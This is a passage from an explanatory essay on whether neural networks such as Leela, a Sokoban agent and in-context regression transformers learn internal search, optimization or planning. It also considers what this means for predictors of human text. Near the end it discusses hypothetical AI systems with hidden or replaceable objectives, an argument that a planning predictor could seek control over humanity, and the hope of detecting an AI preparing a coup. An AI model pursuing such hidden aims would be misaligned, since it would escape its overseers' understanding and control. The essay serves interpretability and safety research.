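In the tree transformer, the goal node acts much like an objective, since changing the goal changes the path the network takes. But the network has no alternatives to choose between as it climbs the tree from the goal, and its fallback method uses a rule that doesn't depend on the goal.

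The evidence that Leela represents candidate lines is stronger, but there is no evidence that it evaluates them. A search program would apply Leela's value output to the position at the end of each line, and no experiment shows that the network does anything similar internally. A direct test would make the end of one line look better or worse without changing how the network represents that line's moves, then check whether the network switches to the other line.

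Leela may also lack the kind of objective that the definition of an optimizer requires. Jenner expects any search in Leela to be specific to chess and to rely heavily on rules of thumb, and thinks it could work without representing the aim of winning. A network like that would search but would not meet the definition. Jenner also thinks Leela is unlikely to have a "goal slot", a place where researchers could insert a different goal for the same search to pursue, although the study did not look for one.

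The rhyming models have something closer to a replaceable objective. When researchers swap the features for one sound with those for another, Claude 3.5 Haiku changes its line endings to match. But a model that only retrieves words associated with a sound would do the same. An internal score for how well the line could end in each candidate word would be evidence of evaluation, if changing the score changed which word the model chose.

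Only the Sokoban network, which learned from reward, has shown candidates, evaluation and selection together, and its evaluation is crude.

### A matter of degree

Under these tests, a network either searches or doesn't, but Jenner places pattern recognition and look-ahead on a spectrum. A network at the look-ahead end would rely on plain tree search without complex rules of thumb, and its success would depend only on something like the depth of the solution. Jenner does not expect to find such a network, and points out that humans don't play this way either.

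p.b. accepts that there may be no sharp boundary but still sees a difference in kind. A strong player recognizes a familiar tactic at a glance, including its later moves. Calculating is different, because the player has to work through positions one at a time, with effort, and can discover things that past experience would not have suggested.

Hubinger and colleagues give a yes-or-no definition, but they also treat optimization as a quantity in a simple model of when training would produce it. Suppose a task contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a budget of P bits of optimization power, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Finding a network that can do x bits of optimization for itself costs f(x) bits. Training spends the rest on ready-made responses, divided among the N situations. The total for each situation is

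(P − f(x))/N + x

If f(x) = x², for example, the total is highest at x = N/2, if the budget allows it. More varied tasks therefore favour more optimization inside the network, but the best solution can still include many stored responses. This would fit a chess network that relies mostly on patterns and sometimes looks ahead. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable assumptions.

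Some researchers guessed that a network trained by reward to play chess well without a search program would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Leela's network plays well without external search, although it learned from search results instead of reward. Its look-ahead is consistent with that guess, but nobody has shown that the network contains a tree search, and its strength could have other sources.

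### Optimization that fits a model to its context

Some of the clearest evidence of optimization inside networks trained by prediction comes from in-context learning tasks that involve no planning. In these tasks, a network picks up a pattern from its input without any change to its weights.

In one set of experiments in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next vector in a sequence. In the simplest task, each vector was the previous one multiplied by a matrix W, plus some noise. Every sequence had a new W, so the network could not memorize W and had to infer it from the vectors it had already seen.

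A standard way to do this is to look for the matrix Φ that makes the squared error on past steps as small as possible:

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖²

Gradient descent starts with an initial Φ and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that lowers L. For instance, the sequence 1, 2, 4 provides two examples, 1→2 and 2→4. Starting from Φ = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the first step gives Φ = 1, and the next two give 1.5 and 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2. The prediction for the number after 4 goes from 4 to 6 to 7, approaching 8.

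A simplified attention head can take the first of these steps. It weights each example by the product of the example's first number and the current number, 4, so the weights are 1 × 4 = 4 and 2 × 4 = 8. The weighted sum of the second numbers is 4 × 2 + 8 × 4 = 40. Multiplying this by the step size gives 4, the same prediction as one step of gradient descent.

Single-layer networks of this simplified kind learned almost exactly this calculation. In deeper networks, including standard transformers, the first layer learned to join each vector to the one before it, forming the examples, and later layers improved the fit. As the sequence grew longer, the error of a seven-layer transformer fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of an algorithm that von Oswald and colleagues had derived in theory. Besides taking gradient steps, this algorithm transforms the inputs so that a step gets closer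 to the best fit.

These networks fit the four-part test for an optimizer better than Leela does. The candidates are possible values of Φ, the gradient shows how to improve the current one, each update selects a better one, and the objective is to reduce squared error. It is less clear whether the network represents that objective explicitly, because the attention head in the example performs arithmetic equivalent to a gradient step but never calculates L. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their result as a toy model of learned optimization and say that its relevance outside controlled tasks needs further study.

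Later studies cast doubt on how general the learned algorithm is. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, a theoretical paper from 2024, proves that next-token training produces one step of gradient descent when the data meet a certain condition, but generally does not produce ordinary gradient descent. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of up to 64 layers on problems with exact solutions. The squared error stopped falling at around 10⁻⁸, nearly a million times higher than the error gradient descent can reach.

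They also made the target numbers ten times larger than in training. If a method's errors grew in proportion to the targets, its squared error would rise by a factor of 100, but the transformer's rose by a factor of 10⁸. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) found similar failures on nonlinear problems, in settings where classical methods generalize exactly. These results suggest that the networks learned a calculation suited to their training data, even if it resembles gradient descent on that data.

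In-context learning can also work without an optimizer of this kind. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. When the set was small, the network identified which chain had produced the sequence and used transition probabilities it had memorized. When the set was large, it looked up which states had followed the current one earlier in the sequence and predicted from their frequencies. With sets of intermediate size, it learned this general method first and later replaced it with memorization.

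A network can find the best fit without searching for it. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) presents a hand-built transformer that calculates the answer to a simple regression problem directly from a formula.

The evidence is weaker still for real language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that ordinary gradient descent on a set of examples gives the same result in any order, while language models are sensitive to the order of examples in the prompt. They confirmed this difference in LLaMa-7B, using ten orderings of eight examples. They also found that learning from examples in the prompt changed the model's output differently from training on those examples. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains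 an open hypothesis.

A network that optimizes a fit still isn't planning actions. It is choosing among descriptions of the data, which it can check against values already in its input. A planner has to predict the results of actions nobody has taken and judge which result is best. In the number example, the network approaches Φ = 2 because that value fits the numbers it has already seen, and it would predict 8 whether or not 8 was a good outcome. Jenner and colleagues likewise call in-context learning quite distinct from the look-ahead they studied. The evidence therefore shows that training on prediction can produce a form of internal optimization, but it cannot fill the gaps in the evidence for planning.

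### From these cases to predicting people

Predicting people might require both inferring what someone wants and working out what they will do to get it. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that it might require a process similar to human judgment, "complete with internal motives". A stronger version of this idea holds that a sufficiently accurate predictor of people must do strong planning internally.

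*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) lends it some support by arguing that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can choose two large prime numbers, multiply them, and write down the product followed by the primes. A model that reads the product must factor it to predict the primes, which is far harder than multiplying them. People also spend hours on some texts, while the model has a fixed number of layers in which to predict each word. Training to predict human text therefore keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability.

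This argument is about what training rewards, not what networks learn. One commenter objected that the best possible score on a task is a poor guide to the score a particular limited system will reach. Yudkowsky's own example illustrates this, since he does not expect the model to factor large numbers. When a prediction is too hard, a network can spread its probability over many options and incur the resulting loss.

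Look-ahead can also lower a predictor's loss when a person's next word depends on a plan. Suppose a predictor that works out the plan gives the right word a probability of 50%, and one that relies on patterns gives it 10%. The first has a loss of 0.7 at that word and the second a loss of 2.3. If only one word in a thousand depends on a plan in this way, planning lowers the average loss by 0.0016. Training may still produce that improvement, but a predictor can be very accurate on average without it.

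Leela is the most favourable case for the stronger claim, because it learned to predict the output of a planner and acquired some look-ahead. But its teacher was a search program that plays better than any human and gave a probability for every legal move. Human text usually supplies only the one word that came next, and much of what people write or play comes from habit or error. Even with such a teacher, Leela's look-ahead fades by about the seventh move, and its last layers sometimes discard a solution. It learned to match the search well in most positions while planning much less.

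A closer test would be to look for planning in models trained on records of human games, but no published study appears to have done this. Jenner told Filan that it would probably be harder than studying Leela, because researchers would first have to use an imperfect probe to read the board from the activations.

The evidence from rhymes covers even less of what the stronger claim requires. The planned word comes at most one line later, and the constraint appears in the previous line. A person's plan in an argument or negotiation may extend over many pages and depend on aims that never appear in the text. In addition, the most detailed result comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had further training after learning to predict text.

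The fixed depth of a forward pass is another obstacle to strong planning. According to Hubinger and colleagues, requiring a network to finish all its computation by the time it gives an output favours ready-made responses, while the ability to store intermediate results favours optimization. Language models have some of this ability because they can reuse activations from earlier words.

Limited depth does not rule out all planning, however. A network can process several possibilities in parallel, and a text often reveals its writer's plan gradually, so the network doesn't have to repeat an hour of thought before each word. A model that writes out its reasoning can also plan for much longer than one forward pass allows. But much of that planning takes place through the text, so the model's success would not show that a single forward pass contains strong planning.

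Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reconstruct an argument that a predictor that plans could have dangerous aims: good prediction requires choosing what to think about, these choices must serve a goal, and most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity. They reply that the goal here would be an accurate prediction, which is very short-term. A process that directs the network's attention would also have no evidence of its choices affecting anything beyond the current computation, so its simplest model of their effects would be limited to that computation. None of the experiments on language models tests this reply, because none has located such a goal.

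### What an existence proof supports

Jenner and colleagues call their findings an existence proof of learned look-ahead "in the wild", meaning in a network not trained to demonstrate it. One convincing example is enough to refute the claim that networks trained to match given outputs can learn only fixed reactions to the present input. Supporters can also argue that look-ahead does not require training by reward, that a network can do some of it in a single forward pass, and that a network can learn it from a planner's final move probabilities without seeing the lines of play the planner searched.

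It is therefore reasonable to expect some internal planning in models that predict people, particularly where a short plan strongly affects the next word. To show that accurate prediction requires look-ahead, researchers would need evidence that networks without it cannot be as accurate, which an example of a network with look-ahead does not provide.

Jenner described the Leela results as "only mildly useful for AI safety". Much of the concern about learned search is about a compact objective that could be wrong or that someone could replace, and Jenner had not expected to find one in Leela. In the interview with Filan, Jenner said the work's effect on reducing existential risk was "probably not that amazing", and suspected that planning in a language model might look quite different.

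A commenter on Jenner's post was more hopeful, suggesting that if similar methods worked on future AI systems, researchers might be able to identify the future actions that explain a system's current ones. They might then detect preparations for a coup even without finding an explicit objective. Jenner agreed that explicit objectives might matter less than the post had suggested, but saw several obstacles. Chess has simple, fully known rules, and researchers can use strong engines to find the correct reason for a move. For a system acting in the real world, they might not have a single example in which they knew why it acted.

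Jenner doubted that the methods were good enough to determine, even for Leela, whether the network was trying to win or pursuing another objective that usually goes along with winning. Jenner was reasonably optimistic that researchers could eventually answer that question, but only with a lot more work.
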